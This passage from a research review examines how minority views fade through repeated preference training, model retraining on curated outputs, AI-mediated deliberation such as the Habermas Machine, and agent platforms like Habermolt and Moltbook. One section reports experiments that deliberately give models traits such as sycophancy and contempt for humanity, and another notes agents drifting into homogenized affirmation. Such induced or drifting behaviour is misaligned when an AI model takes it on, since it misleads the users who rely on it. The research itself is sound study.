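| 0 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | 60 | 69 | 39 | 49 |
| 5 | 60 | 88 | 39 | 76 |
| 10 | 60 | 98 | 39 | 96 |

If the reference stays the same, further rounds change nothing, because the ideal solution depends on the reference and the raters but not on where training starts. If the reference moves, each round multiplies the odds by 1.5 again. In general, t rounds with a penalty of β have the same effect as one round with β/t, so ten rounds with β = 1 match one round with β = 0.1. At the usual strengths, the first round already causes most of the loss of minority values, so repetition matters mainly when each round changes the model only slightly.

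In the columns with a 30 percent start, the model initially leans toward the minority's answer. With a fixed reference, this leaning permanently preserves the minority's answer, which the model keeps giving 61 percent of the time. With a moving reference, the majority's answer becomes the more common one in the third round and has almost completely replaced the minority's by the tenth. Repetition without training often brought out the model's own leaning, but repeated training with a moving reference gradually removes it.

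Besides the earlier assumptions, these figures assume that the raters' split stays the same and that raters keep seeing both answers. The last assumption is doubtful by the tenth round, because a model that gives one answer 98 percent of the time rarely produces both answers for raters to compare.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the sharpening to the KL penalty, which controls two things with a single number: how close the model stays to the reference and how varied its answers are. Their alternative, soft preference learning, gives variety its own weight, α. The trained odds become

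(reference odds)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α).

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a model that starts at 30 percent ends at 58 percent, close to the raters' 60. This version should also be much less sensitive to repetition. Each round raises the previous odds to the power 0.1, so most of the earlier sharpening fades. Even if the reference were reset to the latest model after every round, the majority's answer would rise only to about 61 percent. That follows from the formula, but Slocum and colleagues trained for only one round, so nobody knows whether it would hold in practice.

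More variety also lowers quality. The best results came from settings between standard training and α = 1, and answers got worse as α rose further. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium math problems. On the hardest ones, where the model had up to 128 attempts, the more varied model solved more because it tried different approaches.

### Retraining on outputs that people picked

A moving reference can arise even if nobody sets out to optimize preferences. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, and other developers can train on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes loops of this kind. In each round, a model produces K outputs, a person picks one with probability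 proportional to e^r, and the next model learns to imitate the picks.

If K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and rescales. After t rounds, the result is the same as one round of RLHF with β = 1/t, which matches the pattern in the columns where the reference moves. Smaller menus slow the process. With two outputs per menu, an even starting split and 60 percent of people preferring answer a, the probability of a is 55 percent after one round, 74 percent after five and 89 percent after ten.

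Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where Var is the variance across the model's outputs and r* is the highest reward that any of them can reach. The average therefore keeps rising as long as some outputs have higher rewards than others. In the long run the variance falls to zero and only outputs with the highest reward remain. An answer that people like slightly less than another eventually disappears, while two answers that tie for first place both survive in their original proportions.

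The favored answer can take many rounds to dominate. If people split 51 to 49, it needs nearly 100 rounds to reach 98 percent, even with a very large menu. The theory also assumes unlimited data in each round. With a finite number of picks, chance could remove one of two tied answers, as it did in the copying model.

Adding human data in every round keeps the views in that data from disappearing. If a share s of the training data always comes from a fixed collection of human work, each answer's share of the model's outputs is at least s times its share of the collection. For example, if half the training data were human, a view that makes up a fifth of the human texts would keep at least 10 percent of the outputs. In the 60 to 40 example with a large menu and evenly split human texts, the minority's answer settles at 41 percent if half the data are human and at 13 percent if a tenth are.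 A view that is missing from the human collection has no guaranteed minimum.

Ferbach and colleagues also show that the model can drift only a limited distance from the human data if that data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. That means more than half for a choice of two and more than three quarters for Midjourney's choice of four. Smaller shares might also be enough, since the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

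Their experiments used images, not text. A model trained on photographs of ten kinds of objects generated 50,000 pictures per round, and a program kept 2,500 of them for retraining. When the program favored airplanes, airplanes came to dominate, as expected. In a second test, more relevant to minorities, the program favored pictures that a classifier could identify with confidence, whatever they showed. The ten categories still became increasingly unequal, apparently because some kinds of objects are easier to identify. A rule that favors clear or fluent answers could likewise push out a view that people find harder to express, even if nobody objects to the view itself. When two thirds of the data were real photographs, the categories stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

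### When people want different things

Ferbach and colleagues give every output one reward that everybody shares. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, let the reward vary between people and from one occasion to the next. With large menus, all this variation enters the result through a single number for each output,

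Q(x) = average of e^(utility of x),

and without real data the model converges to whichever outputs have the highest Q. Disagreement among people therefore does not preserve disagreement in the model.

The exponential gives strong feelings more weight than mild ones. Suppose that a reply favoring the parent has a utility of 1 for four people and 0 for the fifth, while a reply favoring the young adult has a utility of 0 for the four. The parent's reply has the higher Q unless the fifth person's utility for the young adult's reply is above about 2.1. Above that point, the process ends up producing only the young adult's reply. A minority with intense preferences can therefore win, but the process does not give a mix of the two replies.

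Zhao and colleagues also show that, without real data, a tiny change in the rewards can change which output wins in the long run. Mixing in enough reference data makes the process stable. The model converges to the same outcome wherever it starts if the human share meets the earlier condition.

The model has a limitation that matters for minorities. It draws the personal part of each output's utility independently, as if a different person judged every item on the menu. In reality, one person compares all the items using the same taste. Suppose four fifths of users always pick a reply that favors the parent if they see one, and the rest always pick one that favors the young adult. If the menus are very large, the picks and the outputs of every later model split four to one, so the minority view survives indefinitely.

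With a menu of four, though, users in the minority often find nothing they like. Their view falls from 20 percent of the outputs to 12 percent after one round, 8 percent after two and 3 percent after five. Under these assumptions, a minority view lasts only if the share of users who hold it times the menu size is more than 1. Larger menus make the majority view take over faster when everyone shares one reward, but they can protect a minority with firm preferences of its own.

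People's tastes may also change as they see more of a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' preferences drift toward the model's average output. Without real data, any output with a large enough head start can then lock in, because the model produces it more and users come to like it more. The output that locks in may reflect the model's original leaning rather than what most people wanted at first. With enough reference data, the process again has a single end point, wherever it starts.

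Models also train on other models' outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyze two models that learn partly from each other. When a model trains in isolation, more human curation always raises its long-run reward. With two models, curating one model's data changes what the other learns from, which in turn affects the first model and can leave it further from what its own users want. A community that trains a model on its own preferences could therefore make the model fit them less well if it also learns from a more widely used model.

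### Traits that mostly fail to grow

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that tendencies in a model's outputs seldom grow from one generation to the next, as they should if these theories described all retraining. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They gave language models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a mystical, blissful tone. Each model then produced training data for the next, and another model rated the trait's strength on a scale up to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

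In one set of tests the training data were free-form documents, to imitate how models learn from internet text. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. In another set the data were answers to users' questions, and amplification was also rare and fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Ten repeats of one successful run, with the same first model and new random seeds, produced no amplification. When traits did grow, the text often became incoherent, in one case turning into rows of lucky emojis.

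The odds formula predicts this stability. In supervised retraining, each model imitates the previous model's outputs and nobody chooses among them, so the factor that represents the raters is 1 and the odds should stay the same. With 250 or 1,000 training examples per cycle, the blissful tone stayed roughly constant, and in other runs it lasted at least 20 cycles. With few examples, traits often faded. Each cycle in these tests restarted from the original model, so an imperfect copy of a trait left the model closer to its original behavior. A minority value learned from a handful of examples could fade in the same way without any majority against it, much as chains of untrained models drift back to their prior.

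Preference training gave different results. Roe and colleagues used DPO, with the newest model's replies as preferred and the original model's replies as rejected. When each cycle continued from the previous model, superstitious optimism and the blissful tone grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The answers mostly stayed coherent, although sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew in only one configuration, with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and stopped growing after the second cycle.

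This matches the difference between a moving and a fixed reference. The continual version penalized movement away from the model that began each cycle, so changes could accumulate across cycles. The restarted version always penalized movement away from the same original model. Restarting therefore looks like an easy precaution for developers who update their models on new feedback.

The match is only approximate, because the preferred reply always came from the newest model. No raters disagreed, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to a 60 to 40 split, and a blissful tone is not a value that some people hold and others reject. The models were also fairly small, and each trait had only 12 test questions. A direct test would train a model over several cycles on feedback from a divided group and track how often it gives the minority's answer. Roe and colleagues mention an earlier experiment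 in which a political bias grew when the old model GPT-2 retrained on its own documents, so supervised loops may not always be harmless.

### Whose ratings count

The theories take the raters' split as given, but that split depends on whom developers ask and how they handle disagreement. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants rated replies to gender-related questions for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. About 85 percent of the replies received differing ratings.

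The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal amounts of data from each group. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. These differences roughly match how strictly each group judged the replies. For example, men had rated the same replies as less toxic than women had.

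The effects are small, but they show that a model picks up differences between groups of raters. If one group supplied most of the data, its standards would presumably have more influence. Ali and colleagues did not test that, because they deliberately kept the groups equal in size.

They also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
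|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating, ignoring the others | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging did almost as well, even though, like a majority vote, it leaves just one rating per reply. The benefit therefore seems to come from keeping some information about how many people objected and how strongly, rather than from keeping each person's view separate. The amount of data also varied between methods, since requiring full agreement discarded most of the replies. Most raters probably wanted lower toxicity, so these results do not measure how well a model represents a minority.

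Comparisons also force raters to choose even if they find several answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia judged three replies to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt, and could accept as many replies as they liked. For 85 prompts, or 79 percent, at least two replies had majority support. A system that keeps only the top answer would discard the others. One set of replies won only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

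The study illustrates the problem using the date of Malaysia's independence. The usual answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent. People in Sabah and Sarawak may find 1963 more meaningful, because their states joined Malaya and Singapore to form Malaysia that year. With a single label, one of these answers counts as correct and the other as wrong.

Participants accepted 65 percent of all the replies they saw. If each judgment were independent, with a 65 percent chance of acceptance, about 80 percent of prompts would have at least two replies with majority support, so the 79 percent figure doesn't show that the replies appealed to different groups. It does show that labeling one answer as best can turn a widely accepted answer into a rejected one. However, the discarded replies were not minority answers, and Chua and colleagues did not train a model on the results.

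An ideal reward model ranks answers by how often they beat randomly drawn alternatives, so which answer ranks highest can also depend on the other answers in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that this makes the rewards sensitive to near-copies, because an answer that a model phrases in many different ways takes up a larger share of the comparisons.

In a retraining loop, this could turn a minority's lead into a loss. Suppose three of five people rank the parent first, the young adult second and a lottery for the bed last. The other two rank the young adult first, the lottery second and the parent last. The parent beats each alternative three to two, but the young adult beats the lottery five to nothing. If more than a fifth of the replies in the comparisons propose a lottery, the young adult gets the highest reward, although only two people rank it first. The lottery gets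 the lowest reward, so training makes replies proposing it rarer. Once they fall below a fifth, the parent gets the highest reward, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

### Rewards that take groups into account

A single reward favors the majority because it adds everyone's preferences together. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, a training method that instead uses maximin, which judges a model by the group it serves worst. Suppose 80 percent of people are satisfied only when the model favors the parent and 20 percent only when it favors the young adult. A model that maximizes average satisfaction always favors the parent. Under maximin, the model favors each patient half the time, because any other split would satisfy one group less than half the time. Repeating the training does not move the model away from this balance, because any shift toward the majority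 would lower its score.

This method lowers average satisfaction from 80 to 50 percent. Group size also stops mattering, so a group of 1 percent would get the same half share as a group of 20 percent. That may be reasonable if the small group faces serious harm, but it is hard to defend if the group merely has unusual tastes or wants something cruel. Somebody has to decide which groups count, and splitting one group into two or leaving one out can change the result. The method also needs a common scale of satisfaction, since a group with low scores for every option would determine the outcome even if its members cared less.

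Another option is to fit a separate reward model for each group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) on 60 simulated raters, of whom 20 preferred short answers, 20 long ones and 20 technical ones. A program sorted the comparisons into three clusters without information about the raters' groups, and the researchers fitted a reward model to each cluster. The table shows how often the predicted choices were right.

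| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |

All three groups gained, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But the single reward model did worse than guessing, so it was easy to beat. The three groups also had the same number of raters despite their labels, so the test shows what happens when tastes conflict, not how a larger group dominates a smaller one. Gopinadh and colleagues did not use the reward models to train a language model.

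Separate rewards divide the data, so each model learns from fewer ratings, and a small minority may supply too few for a reliable fit. The original problem also recurs within each group. If 60 percent of a group's members prefer one answer, a model trained on that group's reward with β = 0.1 still gives that answer 98 percent of the time. Demographic groups are especially likely to contain such splits. In the study by Ali and colleagues, people of the same gender, ethnicity or political orientation agreed only modestly about which replies were toxic.

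The approach works best when each user can get a different answer, such as a longer or shorter reply. A hospital with one free bed would still have to choose between its separate models' recommendations, and a vote among the models would again favor the majority.

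## Studies with human participants and live platforms

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested what people achieve by objecting to statements that an AI system writes on their behalf. At Google DeepMind, they built a pair of language models that writes a shared statement for people who disagree. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

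### From private opinions to a shared statement

A group usually had five members, who never talked to one another directly. Each discussion went through these steps:

1. Every member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. One language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, going by what that member wrote.
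4. A program treats the predicted rankings as ballots and elects a winner. The machine does this several times, and the members then rank the winning statements themselves.
5. Every member privately criticizes the statement that came first.
6. The machine drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. The members rank these too, and finally choose between the old winner and the new one.

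The election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time and stops near-copies from splitting the vote. In a group divided four to one, as in the hospital example, the dissenter cannot change any comparison on which the other four agree. The dissenter therefore has to rely on which drafts reach the ballot, or on majority members who like a statement that acknowledges the other side.

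In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. But people may favor a text because they have put more work into it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, so the gain from the second round did not come from redrafting alone.

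### More weight in the text, fewer dissenters in the group

Tessler and colleagues measured how much minority opinions counted in the group statements by using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For each question, they embedded a plain yes ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and a plain no. They drew a line between the two and recorded where each opinion and each group statement fell along it. An opinion's position on the line correlated fairly well (0.64) with the rating its writer had given on the issue. The researchers then estimated which mix of majority and minority opinions best reproduced the group statement's position.

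Suppose the line for the hospital question runs from 0 (the young adult) to 1 (the parent). The four majority opinions average 0.8, and the dissenter's is at 0.2. A statement at 0.68 gives the dissenter a weight of 20 percent, because 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. If the revised statement moves to 0.62, the dissenter's weight is 30 percent.

In the experiments, minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, about a quarter more than their share. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticizes it, and the revision moves toward the minority's view.

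A statement's position on the line does not show what it says, though. A vague statement that took no side would also sit closer to the middle, so the measure would count it as giving the minority more weight. In a separate comparison, outside raters judged first-round statements against ones that human mediators had written. They thought the machine's statements captured the majority's perspective better but saw no clear difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

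While the minority gained weight in the text, the participants moved somewhat toward the majority. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent.

Both can happen at once because the minority's weight in the text depends on what people wrote at the start, and it doesn't fall if they later change their minds. Suppose a group splits three to two and the revised statement gives the two dissenters a weight of 45 percent. One of them finds this acceptable and changes sides. The group is now split four to one, but the statement still reflects two people's objections. The concession may have caused the switch. Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly were more influenced by the positions others in their group had started with.

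If the same group wrote new opinions on the same question, the machine would start with one dissenter instead of two, and the dissenting view's proportional weight would be 20 percent instead of 40. Tessler and colleagues stopped after one round of critiques and gave their groups a new question each time, so it is unclear whether further critiques would keep correcting the text or whether too few dissenters would soon be left to write them.

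Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect. In a control with 372 people, participants rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages on the two sides, did not change, whereas it rose by 6 to 9 points with the machine. Fadel's AI agents, by contrast, converged after reading only one another's arguments.

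Some of the shifts favored views that had started with less than half the support. Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on traits such as age, income and region. The assembly discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups on five of them, although the evidence for the last three in the table is weak.

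| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

When separate groups all move the same way, the model's own leaning is an obvious possible cause. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far the statements leaned toward a position and how many people moved to it. The estimate was positive (p = 0.15), so a modest influence is still possible. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so the shifts could also have come from spending time thinking about the question.

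### The search for a replication

The experiments date from 2023, and the machine ran on Chinchilla, which newer models have since surpassed. A newer model would not necessarily do better at this task, since the specially trained Chinchilla outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro using only a prompt. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication with new participants.

The closest later test, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. In groups of three, 879 people chatted live while dividing a total of $7,200 in real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but they moved the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. This does not refute the earlier study, because the setup was quite different. Participants chatted openly instead of giving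 their opinions privately, and they decided on a budget instead of a text.

Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and most often gave inclusivity as the reason. But Parisi and colleagues found that participation was no more equal, whether they measured it by survey or from the transcripts. This is a reason for caution about any study that relies on participants' approval, because people can feel that a process included everyone even when the quieter members contributed no more than before.

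### Critics of the machine

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related worry in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, even though its output depends on design choices such as the ranking method and tuning. A dissenter might then accept a statement because a neutral-seeming algorithm produced it, rather than because of what it says.

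Participants in the original study knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In an exploratory analysis, views converged to a similar degree in discussions where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which is some evidence against the objection. However, Parisi and colleagues found that people reported more trust in the conditions where the facilitator was steering the outcome. A direct test would be to show people the same statement and tell half of them that a person wrote it.

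Other critics object to the goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the design overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private space and reduces people to supplying and rating opinions. Sætra adds in *Communications of the ACM* that the study left out mutual respect, trust and empathy, which a discussion between people can build. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think deliberation should be structured to end in consensus.

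In January 2026, some of the original team responded to criticism of this kind in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They write that common ground does not have to mean a single view. A statement can say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people remain free to reject it. They concede that private mediation may build less trust and empathy, but point out that it also spares people the pressure to say what others want to hear. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The paper does not address Cohen and Kugelberg's letter, and where it discusses trust, its concern is that people will trust algorithms too little.

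A statement that records disagreement would answer much of the criticism on behalf of minorities. The machine can write one, but its designers trained it to produce statements that people endorse, and nothing in that training specifically rewards recording a dispute. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also identify ways a minority could lose out before anyone votes. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English, and the model that drafts candidate statements had no mechanism to keep them diverse beyond a rule against exact duplicates. The election rule is easier to adjust, and they note that designers could choose one that gives minorities extra weight.

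Their plan for larger groups would add more rounds of aggregation. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

Nobody has tested this plan, and its effect on a minority could depend on who sits together. Suppose 200 of the residents favor the young adult in the hospital dilemma. If two of them sit at every table, all 100 statements may lean toward the parent, leaving the second stage with no dissenting statement. If the 200 fill 20 tables of their own, their view reaches the second stage in 20 statements. Small losses would also compound, so if each stage cut the minority's weight by a tenth, 27 percent of it would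 be gone after three stages.

### Summaries that nobody can correct

Most AI summaries of public opinion have no critique step. On two questions, the one-pass summaries in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* were slightly worse for people who felt outnumbered and for people whose opinions a program flagged as unusual. The summaries were also worse for people with flagged opinions across the study's main dataset, DeliberationBank, which holds 300 opinions on each of ten questions. That gap hardly varied among 18 language models, from 0.031 to 0.040, so switching to a better summarizer would not have closed it.

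These people were not always a minority in the usual sense. To find unusual opinions on a yes-or-no question, a program looked within each side for texts whose embeddings were far from their neighbors'. It flagged somebody who thought tariffs were good because they "restart conversations about race and ethnicity", although many others may have supported tariffs for ordinary reasons. One person who felt outnumbered had given a common answer, that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and more data was needed. The people the program flagged and the people who felt outnumbered overlapped by less than 10 percent.

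Neither definition depends on how many people hold a view, so a minority whose members argue in familiar terms and know that others share their view may or may not do better.

These gaps are compatible with the proportional weight that minorities had in the Habermas Machine's first statements, because a text that gives everyone equal weight ends up closer to the larger group. In the hospital example, the proportional statement at 0.68 is 0.12 away from the majority's average and 0.48 away from the dissenter. A dissenter asked to rate how well it captured their view would rightly give it a lower score. Critiques narrowed that distance in groups of five, but it is an open question whether they would do so for a summary of 300 opinions.

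### Representatives that sound alike

On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents take part in discussions on behalf of absent users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes, then joins discussions by itself, writes an opinion for its user and ranks the statements competing to become the group's position. It can also propose a statement of its own. The site elects a winner by the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever someone joins or edits something. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

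When agents wrote from their notes alone, the average similarity between two opinions in the same discussion was 0.745, where 1 would mean identical in meaning. When an agent first interviewed its user about the topic, the average was 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar (0.747).

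Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic is replacing the information the agent has about its user. That would fit the low diversity that Xu and colleagues found among agents playing different nationalities. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with.

Users could repair the damage by editing any of their agents' opinions or rankings, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. But only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. In the Habermas Machine, by contrast, minorities gained weight because every participant had to write a critique. When correction is optional, an agent's mistakes about a minority view will probably go uncorrected.

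Low and colleagues also compared the site's method with nine other ways of producing a group statement. Two AI judges decided, for each agent, whether a statement represented its user better than a one-pass summary did. The site's method won 62 percent of the clear decisions with one judge and 93 percent with the other. A method that drew its candidates from distinctive minority positions won 14 and 23 percent. But this score measures how many agents a statement suits, so a statement could score well and leave the minority out entirely.

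Habermolt has also produced little real repetition so far. Each agent ranked the statements in a discussion only once, and 82 percent of opinions never changed. The site continually recalculates its winner, but mostly because new agents join.

### Five months of Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where only AI agents post, though people set the agents up and can steer them. Early studies disagreed about whether its agents were becoming more alike. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that during Moltbook's first weeks, the average content of a day's posts soon stabilized, but individual posts remained varied, and agents barely reacted to feedback or to the agents they talked to. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes replies that converged on "homogenized affirmation" even though the agents had different personas. *MoltNet* (2026)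 followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that their posts matched their declared personas only weakly, and less so the more the agents interacted.

A longer record suggests that the range of what agents post slowly narrows. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments from January to June 2026 and analyzed 30,076 agents that posted regularly. For each week, they measured how much an agent's posts differed in meaning from one another and from the most similar posts by other agents. Over time, agents repeated themselves more and their posts became slightly more like those of other agents. Their posts also moved a little further from what people were writing on Reddit.

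The two datasets cover different lengths of time, which may explain part of the conflict with Li and colleagues, whose data covered less than a month. The studies also use different measures. Posts on a network can cover a wide range of topics, and so have low average similarity, even if each post has a near-copy somewhere.

A minority of agents stayed novel. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 agent owners on the site and surveyed 53 owners of distinctive agents. Owners of the more novel agents cared more about novelty, supplied material from their own particular interests and changed it when the output became repetitive. Intervening more often was not linked to novelty. Communities with more of these agents also had more varied posts from everyone else. These findings are associations, because the researchers chose agents by their novelty and then looked for explanations, and varied communities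 may just attract unusual agents.

None of these results measure values. Two posts about different subjects are far apart in meaning even if their writers share every moral conviction, while two opposing posts about abortion may be close. The "minority" that stayed novel was a minority in style and subject, and its members may have held ordinary opinions. There is also no comparison with an agent posting alone, which might become repetitive after months of following the same instructions, even without reading anyone else's posts. Li and colleagues' finding that agents hardly respond to one another makes that explanation more plausible.

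### What live platforms have not recorded

No published study of a live platform has followed a known minority value through several rounds of aggregation. Researchers would have to record what people think before the first round, keep the text that each round passes on, and ask the same people again at the end. The citizens' assembly came closest, but it was a research exercise with no decision-making power, and it never revisited a question. Habermolt stores opinions, rankings and statements, so it could support such a study if more users checked what their agents wrote. Moltbook is unsuitable because nobody knows which of its posts express a person's actual views.

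Older platforms such as Pol.is may be a better source of evidence. Pol.is groups thousands of participants by how they vote on one another's comments, so it has a record of who disagreed with whom. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues for using AI to summarize discussions on that scale, but warns that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. A platform that added such summaries could compare them with its voting records after every round.

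## Tests of ways to detect and slow the loss

To show that a discussion removed a view, researchers need a record of who held it beforehand. *The Deliberative Illusion* builds this record with DelibTrace, a framework that tracks facts and positions from round to round.

### Following facts and positions

GPT-5 first splits the background to an issue into atomic facts, short statements that someone could check separately. It merges overlapping facts and marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how people judge the issue. Each agent then gets some of the facts and a starting answer of yes or no. On the hospital question, one agent might get the fact that the parent's children have no other carer, and another that the young adult is more likely to recover. After each round, a language model lists the facts and the answer in each agent's text.

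Fact retention is the share of the original facts that still appear in at least one agent's text. Stance entropy measures how divided the agents are:

H = −Σ p(θ) log p(θ),

where p(θ) is the share of agents that give the answer θ. With natural logarithms, H is 0.69 for an even split, 0.50 for a four-to-one split and zero if everyone agrees.

The researchers ran three-round discussions of 710 personal disputes from Reddit and 1,044 issues in the news. The table shows the percentage of critical facts that remained in the discussions of news issues when every agent read what all the others wrote.

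| Model | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 66 | 44 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 | 100 | 85 | 73 | 65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 100 | 92 | 80 | 72 |

Across all models, topics and networks, groups lost between 22 and 72 percent of their critical facts, and GPT-4.1's agents also became steadily less divided. In most experiments on positions, the largest loss came in the first exchange. Groups kept losing facts at a substantial rate in rounds 2 and 3, so ending a discussion early may preserve more of the evidence for a view than of the view itself.

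Most of this loss came from interaction between agents. On the news issues, GPT-4.1's agents lost 68 percent of the critical facts in discussion, but 19 percent when they went through three rounds without reading what the others wrote.

DelibTrace also scores how well each agent retains its own facts, and it reports larger losses on this measure, from 61 to 85 percent. But the score divides the number of facts an agent kept by the number it either received or mentioned, so learning from others counts as a loss. An agent that starts with four facts, keeps them all and adds four from its peers would score only 50 percent. The group-level figures in the table don't have this problem.

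The missing facts seem to matter. After one round, GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining anywhere in the group would give a misleading picture of the issue in about a third of cases. After three rounds, this rose to 65 percent of the disputes and 58 percent of the news issues. The researchers also tested groups on a separate set of clear-cut disputes, using only cases that a single model with all the facts had judged correctly. The groups reached the wrong verdict 19 percent of the time, but some of those errors may be ordinary variation because of how the cases were selected.

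Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions from converging but hardly changed how many facts survived, so a minority could keep its answer and still lose the evidence that might persuade others. On news issues, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 percent of the critical facts, while groups of three GPT versions kept 36 percent. Groups of only Gemini or only Qwen kept even more, so the gain may come from including models that retain more facts rather than from mixing models.

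### A short measurement procedure

DelibTrace starts from a known distribution of views, and Fadel and colleagues add a comparison with the same agents working alone. Together these suggest a procedure that anyone running a multi-round system could follow:

1. **Record independent answers.** Ask every agent for its answer and reasons before it reads anything from the others, and ask again in private after the last round. If the private answer has changed, the agent has abandoned its view. If the private answer is the same but the agent stopped stating it, the view has gone silent.
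2. **Run a solo reference** for the same number of rounds. This identifies abandoned views that the agents would have dropped anyway.
3. **Track stance variance by round,** both in the group and in the solo reference. This reveals when views are being abandoned or going silent, but it can't tell the two apart.
4. **Check the final text against the initial positions,** one position at a time. This catches views that agents voiced and the writer left out.

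None of these steps detects a view that appears in the final text but has no influence on the decision. One could check for this by comparing the decision with what each participant wanted, as Anthis and colleagues did with budgets, or by repeating the last step without the dissenter to see whether the decision changes.

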